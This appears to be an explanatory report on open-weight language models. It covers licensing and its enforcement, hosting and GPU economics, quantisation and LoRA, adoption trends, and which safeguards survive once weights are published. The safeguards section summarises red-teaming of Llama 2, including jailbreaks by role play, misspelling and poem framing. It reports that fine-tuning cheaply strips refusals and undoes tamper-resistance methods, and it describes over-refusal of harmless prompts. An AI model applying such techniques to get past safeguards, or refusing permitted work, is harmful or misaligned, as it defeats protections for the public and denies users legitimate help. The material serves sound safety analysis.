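A laboratory that rents the model must also follow the host's terms, which can be stricter than the licence on the weights. For example, the data and AI company Databricks offers Moonshot's Kimi models, but its terms forbid customers to use the models or their output to train or distil any AI system that competes with Kimi. The laboratory might therefore have different rights to the same text depending on whether it ran the model itself or paid Databricks to run it.

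The last case is a company in Munich that wants to use Llama 4 to read photographs of damaged machine parts. Meta's licence does not allow this. Using the model only for text would not help, since the restriction applies to the whole model. But the company could buy a finished inspection product built on Llama 4 by an American firm, because end users are exempt. It is less clear whether it could rent API access to Llama 4 from an American host and build the inspection system itself, since it would then be more of a developer than an end user. It would be simpler to use a different model, such as Mistral's Pixtral 12B, which processes images and has an Apache licence.

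The Munich company's competitor in Zurich could run Llama 4 without any of these problems, because Switzerland is not in the EU. An American company's German subsidiary is a harder case, because it is a separate company with its principal place of business in Germany, while its parent's is in the United States.

### Compliance and enforcement

Many users ignore even the easiest rules. Lambert wrote that Meta and Moonshot have both asked for labels on products and that "almost no one complies". This is one commentator's impression, not a count, but some examples are easy to find. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which it had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on R1's output. The licence required a name beginning with "Llama", so DeepSeek openly broke the rule unless Meta had agreed to an exception. The chipmaker Nvidia followed it when it named a model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

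Lambert called the Muse licence "complex and unproven in court" and expected many companies to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Suing over a missing label would cost Meta money and annoy the developers it wants to attract.

The legal basis for such a lawsuit is also uncertain. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can be infringing copyright, which gives the owner stronger remedies than a breach of contract would. But copyright protects what people create, and an automatic process sets the values of a model's weights. If courts decided that copyright does not cover weights, developers would have to rely mainly on the licence as a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Meta asked people to accept its terms before they downloaded Llama 2, but someone who copied the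 files from a friend might never have accepted them.

Licence rules about a model's output have the same weakness. US copyright law requires a human author, so a developer may have no copyright in what its model writes. Meta can enforce its licence against people who agreed to it, but it would have trouble stopping anyone else from training on Llama's replies once they were posted online. It would also have to prove that the training examples came from Llama, which would be hard against a laboratory that kept its data secret.

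Developers have a much better chance of enforcing the clauses about hosts. A host has to advertise its models to sell them, so Moonshot or Meta can find it with a web search. Meta itself named seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day. Hosts also have money, lawyers and business customers who would dislike a legal dispute, and they will want access to the developer's next model. The 700-million-user clause probably works for similar reasons. The few companies it covers are well known, and none could hide for long that it was running Llama in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

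Private use is much harder to police. Meta demonstrated Muse Spark Open on two connected desktop computers, and it cannot see what a person does with the model on computers like these. If Meta found out about a forbidden use, it could end the user's licence and demand that they delete the files, but it could not delete them itself or check that the user had done so.

Acceptable use policies are weakest against people who intend harm. Llama 2's policy forbids fraud and malicious software, but both are already crimes in most countries. Someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about losing a licence, and can download Mistral 7B instead, which has no such policy. Use policies still have some influence on companies that care about their contracts. They give a host a reason to drop an abusive customer, and they can lead an engineer or a company lawyer to stop a questionable project.

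Meta bans military use of Llama. US national security agencies and their contractors had a reason to wait for Meta's permission, but Chinese researchers went ahead without it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the researchers, some from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its use policy. Days later, Meta announced that it would let the US agencies and contractors use Llama despite the ban.

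## What developers gain and pay when they can download the model

A company that wants to build on a language model can buy a closed service, pay a host to run an open-weight model, or run one on its own machines. The choice depends on price, quality, privacy, how much control the company wants over the model, and how much of the work it can do itself.

### Closed services, hosts and a company's own machines

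Hosted open models tend to be cheap because many companies can sell access to the same model. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests to dozens of companies that run models. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five sellers offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which Anthropic probably set. In the summer of 2025, a million input tokens cost an average of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

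Prices for open models can rise too. Mozilla reported that DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output tokens in August 2026. But a customer who dislikes a developer's price can look for another company that hosts the same model.

The best closed models are some months ahead of the best open ones, and on some tasks they lead by a wide margin. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41% on a test of finding several details in a million-token text. An open model run by an outside host may also perform worse than the developer's own version, because hosts can save money by quantising the model.

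A company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send its text to anyone, whereas closed services and hosts both receive their customers' text. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood that some companies mistakenly fear an open model would make their private data public. But a company that runs its own model has to arrange its own security audits and proof of compliance with health privacy law, which closed services usually include.

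Developers who run a model themselves can also keep it from changing, whereas a prompt that works well with one version of GPT-4 may work less well with the next. This stability matters to a hospital that has tested a system before using it, or to a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment. Developers who use a hosting company get most of this stability too, since they can take the same weights elsewhere if the company drops the model.

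The developer of a closed model maintains the servers, filters requests and watches for abuse. A company that hosts an open model maintains the servers but may leave the filtering to its customers, and a company that runs its own copy has to do all three. Muse Spark Open's model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends adding guardrails suited to each use.

The work of running open models discourages many developers. In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaints about open models were computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment (23%). Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough. Developers who had given up on open models named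 operational problems more often than those still using them, but the two groups complained about cost and compliance about equally often. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

A company that has the weights can adapt a model to its own work. Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program also stores the latest adjustment to each weight and running averages of earlier ones. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 117 gigabytes for Mistral 7B's 7.3 billion weights.

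Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small number of new ones. Most of a model's weights form matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. In each layer of Mistral 7B, for example, a matrix W of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers calculates the queries for attention. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, so that for an input x the output becomes:

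W x + B A x

A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to a much shorter list, say 16, and B expands these back to 4,096. Together A and B have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The length of the shorter list, here 16, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated a change BA can make to W.

Adding such pairs to all four attention matrices in each of Mistral 7B's 32 layers creates about 13.6 million new weights, 0.19% of the model. Only these need the 16 bytes each, about 0.2 gigabytes in total. The original weights must still be in memory, but they can be quantised, so one ordinary graphics card is enough to fine-tune the model.

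The new weights, called an adapter, fit in a 27-megabyte file, so a company can keep one copy of the model and a separate adapter for each task or customer. Nagle and Yue write that LoRA's results are comparable to those of full fine-tuning, although an adapter this small limits how much new material the model can learn.

Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they decide which models to offer it for, and the customer cannot take the result elsewhere. A developer who downloads the weights has neither limit but must pay for the hardware. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes free tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. At 16 bytes per weight, fine-tuning all 816 billion weights would take 13 terabytes of memory, as much as 163 H100 chips have. With LoRA and the original weights stored at 8 bits each, two servers with eight H100s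 each could be enough.

### Quantisation and memory

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. In a simple version, a program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and sets a scale for each block. With 4 bits, a weight can take one of 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.14, the program sets the scale to 0.02, because 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. A weight of 0.053 in that block is 2.65 times the scale, so the program rounds this to 3 and stores it, and the model later uses 3 × 0.02 = 0.06.

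Such errors partly cancel out, because the model adds up thousands of products at each step. Quality usually drops very little at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which makes a 4-bit file about an eighth larger than the size given in the table below.

The memory for the weights is their number times the bits for each, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes.

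| Model | Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 billion | 14.6 GB | 7.3 GB | 3.7 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |

AI models usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight of them has 640, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*.

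Mistral 7B fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory at 8 or 4 bits per weight, but at 16 bits it would leave almost no memory for anything else. Llama 3 70B needs two H100s at 16 bits and one at 8 bits. At 4 bits it also fits on an expensive laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B fits on the eight-GPU server at 8 bits, with 235 gigabytes free, but not at 16 bits.

A model needs some of that free space for the key-value cache, which grows with every token of every request. By the same calculation as for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B stores 320 KiB per token. With the weights at 8 bits, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 30,000 tokens, or only 15 simultaneous requests of 2,048 tokens each, counting the prompt and the reply. The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and room for about 106.

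The effect on speed is large. Baranwal (2026), in *Token Economics Across Traffic Profiles on Dedicated GPUs*, measured Llama 3.3 70B, a later version with the same number of weights, on both the H100 and the H200. The H200 generated 2,036 tokens per second across all requests, and the H100 generated at most 335.

Muse Spark Open is too large for the eight-GPU server at 8 bits, but Meta ran it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together, they can hold the weights at 8 bits with about 200 gigabytes to spare, but not at 16 bits. A single machine could hold them at 4 bits.

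The model is fast enough to use on such machines because it is a mixture of experts, with only 42 billion parameters active for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the computer has to read about 42 gigabytes from memory for each token. Meta gives the Mac's reading speed as 1.2 terabytes per second, which allows at most 29 tokens per second, or about twice that if both machines can read at the same time. A dense model of the same total size would take two thirds of a second per token on one machine's bandwidth. These speeds suit one person, but a company with thousands of customers would need a server.

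### Renting a GPU or paying by the token

A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a host charges only for the tokens it processes. Baranwal works for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells both GPU rental and pay-per-token access, and published figures for comparing the two in July 2026. An H200 GPU cost $3.44 an hour, and pay-per-token access to Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.65 per million tokens. Baranwal's test requests each had 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens.

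At $3.44 an hour, the GPU costs $82.56 a day. For the same money, a customer can buy 127 million tokens from the service, enough for about 62,000 requests, assuming it charges the same price for input and output. A company with fewer daily requests than that would spend less by paying by the token.

At full capacity, the GPU generates 2,036 tokens per second and processes as many input tokens, for a total of 352 million tokens a day. The break-even point of 127 million tokens a day is 36% of that capacity. Baranwal put it at 72% by counting only output tokens, which would be right if the service did not charge for input.

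Counting input tokens can change which option is cheaper for a typical business. Baranwal describes a company whose GPU runs at 80% of capacity for eight hours a day, 30% for another eight and 10% overnight, an average of 40%. By Baranwal's method, the GPU costs this company 80% more than the service would. If input tokens are counted as well, the GPU costs about 10% less.

Capacity also depends on how many requests arrive at once. The GPU must read all of the model's weights from memory to write one token, but one read can serve every request in progress. Baranwal measured the cost of a million output tokens at $20.32 with one request at a time, $2.73 with eight and $0.45 with 128. The service charges $1.30 for a million output tokens and the input that goes with them.

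With 128 requests at once, however, users waited an average of 4.4 seconds for a reply to begin. Baranwal estimated that a chatbot that must nearly always start replying within half a second can handle only 8 to 16 requests at a time. At 8, it would cost more than twice as much as the service, even if it were busy day and night.

Hosts can sell tokens cheaply because they keep their GPUs busy by combining many customers' requests. They may also pay less for their chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs the largest cloud companies $1.17 an hour to own and run. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H200 vs MI300X* puts the cost of running the model on an H200, at ownership prices, as low as $0.093 per million tokens, a seventh of what DigitalOcean charged. Those tokens were mostly input, which is cheaper to process than output, so the host's margin is smaller than this gap suggests.

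Since July, price changes have favoured paying by the token. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price of a token fell by 39% in a month while GPU rents rose. If the hosted price of Llama 3.3 70B also fell by 39%, to $0.40, the break-even point would rise from 36% to 59% of capacity. The price of any one model may have fallen less, since the average also drops when customers switch to cheaper models.

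GPU rents had been rising for a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reported that GPUs without a contract were sold out from February. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave an average of $2.74 for completed rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) listed Amazon's price for eight H100s as $47.76 an hour. At these rates, the eight-H100 server needed for Llama 3.1 405B cost between $526 and $1,146 a day, even if nobody used it.

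These figures exclude staff costs. At July's prices, running an H200 at full capacity would save $146 a day, or about $4,400 a month, compared with the pay-per-token service, which is less than an engineer earns in most rich countries. Running a model to save money therefore makes sense mainly for a company with enough steady work to keep many GPUs busy. For smaller users, privacy and control are better reasons to run their own model. They can also run a small model on a computer they already own.

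### Downloads and derivatives

Developers quickly adopted models from Mistral and Meta, then moved on just as quickly. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, which counts downloads and records derivatives, the models that people make from an existing one, usually by fine-tuning. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these records to track about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026.

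European models were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, almost entirely because of Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta then took the lead with Llama 3, and its share reached 44% in August 2024, a month after it released Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen models later overtook Meta's. Their share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was down to 11% and Europe's to 4%.

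Cumulative downloads changed more slowly because they include the earlier years. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's complete records of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and includes image and sound models. Among models created in the last year of that period, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Most of the rest went to individuals and online communities. Lambert and Brand used a different method and also date the Chinese lead to the summer of 2025, so the shift is probably real.

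Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated software test may download the same model many times a day. The counts also mostly reflect small models, since those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six competitors, including Mistral, OpenAI and Nvidia.

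Usage through hosts also shifted to Chinese developers, but different companies led. On OpenRouter, Meta had 37.4% of the tokens processed by leading open models in January 2025. A year later, none of its models was in the monthly top ten, while DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had 27.2%.

Researchers have moved to Chinese models as well. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers about language models. Among papers from 2026 that used only one model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen.

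Lambert nevertheless observed that developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. If so, Chinese companies lead because they have released more and better models, and many developers would switch to a Western model that was equally good.

Open weights have also created work for intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that repackage models, for example by quantising them for laptops, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. Quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Hosts have grown even faster. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the host Fireworks processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API processed at the end of March.

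### Why cheaper models had a small share

Open models had only 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although they cost much less. Nagle and Yue compared open and closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores, and found that the open ones were used 63% to 88% less. Customers also used GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen3 235B, even though Qwen3 scored higher on science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming, at less than a tenth of the price.

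Nagle and Yue calculated what customers would have saved by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. The average price would have fallen by about 70%. They estimated savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market for 2025. The estimate is very rough, because it extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles less than 1% of that market, and treats a benchmark score as a full measure of quality. Open models do relatively worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so some customers may have found that the closed model worked better.

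Nagle told Eastwood that companies build whole systems around one closed model and would have to pay to rebuild them if they switched, a cost that price lists do not show. Some buyers also worry about the reliability or security of open models, or about models from China. Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons for staying with closed models in their data.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical buyers, because they can switch models easily. Nagle and Yue expected them to use open models more than other buyers do, which would mean that other buyers neglect open models even more. Longpre and colleagues considered the platform too limited to be a reliable guide to the use of open models.

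On OpenRouter, the pattern has since reversed. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August 2026 were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The investor Tunguz put the open models' share of tokens at 69.1%. If they still cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models, as they did in 2025, they would account for only about a quarter of spending.

### Closed models as the best buy in late 2026

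By the autumn of 2026, closed developers were competing much harder on price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) found that an open model was the best choice at only 3% of budgets on 31 October, down from 41% in June. Village sells software and promotes its product in the article, but it describes its method in some detail.

Village estimated each model's ability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from what people paid to run them. It then set 201 budgets, from 1% to three times what GPT-5 costs per task, and picked the most capable model within each budget. In June, DeepSeek V4 Flash alone was the pick for nearly a third of the budgets. OpenAI then released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, and these and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash at most of those budgets.

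Open models have lost and regained this lead several times. They were the best buy at 42% of budgets in mid-2024, 7% in early 2025 and 52% in September 2025. Usually one cheap, strong open model becomes the best buy at many budgets until a closed developer undercuts it. Village suggests that closed companies can do this because they distil small models from their own best ones. The 3% in October was the lowest share since the figures began in 2024, but it predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

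The measure counts only winners, so an open model that is slightly worse than a closed one at the same price adds nothing to the open share. The share also depends on the range of budgets. It rose to 16% when Village extended the range from 0.3% to ten times GPT-5's cost, because tiny open models win at the lowest budgets. Public benchmarks probably favour open models, which makes the overall result more convincing.

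Village used the prices of hosted services, so its result is weak evidence about costs for companies that run models on their own hardware. A closed model was usually the better purchase that month for a customer who only wanted the best answers for a given sum and did not mind sending text to the developer. But a hospital that had to keep its records on its own servers could not buy a copy of GPT-6 Luna to run there.

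## Which safeguards survive when weights are published

A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use of a model, and the developer of a closed model can combine several. Suppose a fraudster asks a hosted model for emails that will trick pensioners out of their savings. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests and add filters that block the prompt or the reply. It can also monitor its service, notice hundreds of similar requests and close the account. If many people find the same way around the refusals, the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. It can also leave texts on some dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, out of the training data so that the model learns little about them.

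The choice of training data and the trained refusals are the only safeguards that change the weights, so only they are in the files that people download. The others are programs and people outside the model.

| Safeguard | After the weights are published |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays in the weights, and takes some effort to undo |
| Trained refusals | Stay in the weights, but are easy to remove |
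| Safety instructions in the system prompt | Depend on the user |
| Filters on prompts and replies | Depend on the user |
| Patches | Depend on users installing a new version |
| Monitoring | Lost, except where a host does it |
| Account bans | Lost, except where a host imposes them |
| Withdrawal | Lost |

Hosts can filter and log traffic and ban customers, much as closed developers do. But a banned customer can switch to a less careful host or run the model at home. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests, whereas the public versions of closed American models have further safeguards around them.

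### Why a release is permanent

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and users did not have to do anything to get it.

The publisher of an open-weight model can't replace the copies on other people's machines. If the model has a fault, the publisher can release a corrected version, delete the old files from its own page and ask other hosts to remove them. Careful users will probably switch, but anyone who wants the fault will keep the old version. Models derived from the old version may also carry the fault under different names.

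A publisher therefore has to prepare for misuse nobody has thought of yet, while a closed developer can respond when it happens. Like any later open model, the first LLaMA can't be recalled, but newer models have made it obsolete for nearly every purpose, including harmful ones. Permanence matters more as models become capable of serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

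Publishers can at least delay releasing the weights, which is the irreversible step. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported on 23 October that the model was available in Moonshot's apps and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared. For nearly two weeks, Moonshot could still have corrected or withdrawn the model. That is long enough to notice an obvious fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but a rare fault could easily take longer to appear.

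### Llama 2's refusals

Meta put much more work into refusals for Llama 2 than Mistral did for its first models. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, along with safe answers for the model to learn from. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Some disguised the request with role play, misspellings or false premises. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so the team switched to preference training with the safety reward model.

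Touvron and colleagues then used context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collected the model's reply, and fine-tuned the model to give the same reply without the instruction. This moved the effect of the instruction from the prompt, which any user can change, into the weights. The technique sometimes made good answers vague, so the team kept a new reply only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

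More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to provoke the models into harmful behaviour. Some early versions called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it. Others produced harmful content when a tester asked for it as a song or poem. The team trained the models on the prompts that had worked and tested them again. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of successful prompts per skilled tester fell from 1.8 an hour to 0.45, or one every two hours or so.

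For the final evaluation, Meta used 1,974 hostile prompts, about a third of them conversations with several turns. Three people rated each reply from 1, a severe violation, to 5, safe and very helpful. A reply counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it 1 or 2. Llama 2's chat models had low violation rates at every size, similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and Falcon. MPT and Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers had made from the first LLaMA, did worse. Longer conversations tended to produce more violations with every model.

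The comparison has some weaknesses. Meta tested only in English, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their content standards probably favoured Llama 2. Falcon did well partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long, so they had little room for harmful content but were also not very helpful.

Meta also published the base models, which had none of this training. On ToxiGen, a test that measures how often a model writes toxic text about groups of people, the 70-billion-parameter base model did so 24.6% of the time and the chat version 0.01%. Anyone who wanted toxic text could download the base model. Touvron and colleagues told its users to take extra care in tuning and deploying it, but Meta could not enforce this. Even in a chat model, anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove trained refusals, which critics of open release cite as a reason to withhold weights.

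The refusals also affected honest users. Llama 2 wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Words like "bomb" could trigger a refusal, and false refusals became more common as Meta added more safety data. Touvron and colleagues admitted that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far".

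In its paper on Mistral 7B, Mistral used a mistaken refusal to show its model's advantage over Meta's Llama 2. The company asked both models how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Mistral 7B explained how, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused. Mistakes like this give even honest developers a reason to weaken a model's refusals.

### System prompts and separate filters

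Mistral released its first chat model without a moderation mechanism, but suggested a system prompt for developers who wanted moderation. The prompt told the model to answer with care and avoid harmful content. Mistral reported that, with this prompt, the model declined all 175 harmful requests in a test set. The prompt can help a company keep its customer service chatbot from embarrassing it, but anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

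Meta offered a more elaborate optional safeguard, Llama Guard 2, with Llama 3. It is a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to classify text instead of chatting. It takes a conversation and a list of hazards, labels the text safe or unsafe, and identifies the hazard if the text is unsafe. Developers can edit the list, so a medical app could allow discussion of drugs that a children's app would block.

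Its successor, Llama Guard 3, came out with Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the filter reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks, but also blocked more harmless requests. It adds relatively more computation when it protects a smaller model, as in small, cheap products. Checking a text with an 8-billion-parameter filter takes about 2% as much computation as running Llama 3.1 405B on the same text, but as much as running Llama 3 8B.

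Publishing a good filter such as Llama Guard helps the many developers who want to prevent misuse of their products but couldn't train one themselves. A malicious user, however, can run the language model without the filter.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in the weights harder to remove. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it still works after someone alters the model.

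Circuit breaking uses a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones. It trains the model so that its internal calculations on the harmful examples become unrelated to what they were before, while those on the harmless examples stay the same. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of a dangerous subject instead of teaching it to refuse. Latent adversarial training disturbs the internal calculations during training in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. A third method, TAR, simulates attempts at tampering during training and adjusts the weights to make them fail.

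*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier tests and found that further training consistently undid such safeguards within several hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. This is probably because post-training usually leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes its behaviour only superficially. Other researchers had found that TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

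Users can damage these safeguards without meaning to. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned a model protected this way for its own business might weaken the safeguard without knowing it existed.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full data for one model and versions without text related to biological threats for the others.

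Closely examining hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computation, so the team filtered them in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data. The team then used a small language model to select which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

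The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

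On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

Filtering's main advantage was that it made the missing material hard to add later. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on other subjects did not restore the knowledge, since the models had never had it.

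That is still only about 0.06% of the tokens used to build the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, and they expect good training text to be the greater obstacle. WMDP and its source material, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous text, cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

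A filtered model can also use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. The team wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, so a search tool could supply some of a model's missing knowledge. This matters less if the user could have found and understood the same passage alone. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination held up when the team both trained the models further and supplied the passages.

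The team also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text and sometimes got models that were easier to trick into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or try to help with a crime without any special knowledge. Meta had earlier left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data, partly so that developers could use the model to detect hate speech, and observed that models trained on less filtered data needed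 fewer safety examples later.

These results may not fully apply to the best open-weight models. The test models were small, handled only text and had no chat training. They were also weaker than other open models of their size, and a stronger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Filtering can also deprive legitimate researchers of useful knowledge. A closed developer could train its model on filtered data and give a database of the missing material only to biologists it trusts. The publisher of an open-weight model can't distinguish between users in this way, because everyone gets the same files.

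### Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta took a different approach in October 2026, giving Muse Spark Open "additional safety post-training" because it was going to publish the weights. Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and found that the model met the thresholds in its own safety framework. In the announcement, Meta encouraged developers to customise the model but did not say whether the extra training would survive further fine-tuning. Earlier post-training safeguards have not lasted, so Meta would need to show that these do.

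Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to improve this ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. To limit what the model could do, Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

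An internal test measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack in a controlled environment, with three attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

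The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model is still good at hacking by this measure. This is probably partly because finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as finding and fixing one, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues could also remove a fairly separate body of knowledge before their models had learned anything, whereas Moonshot was adding to an existing model.

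AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not promise to make the model harmless. The company said Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also put the model behind DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which it would otherwise have beaten.

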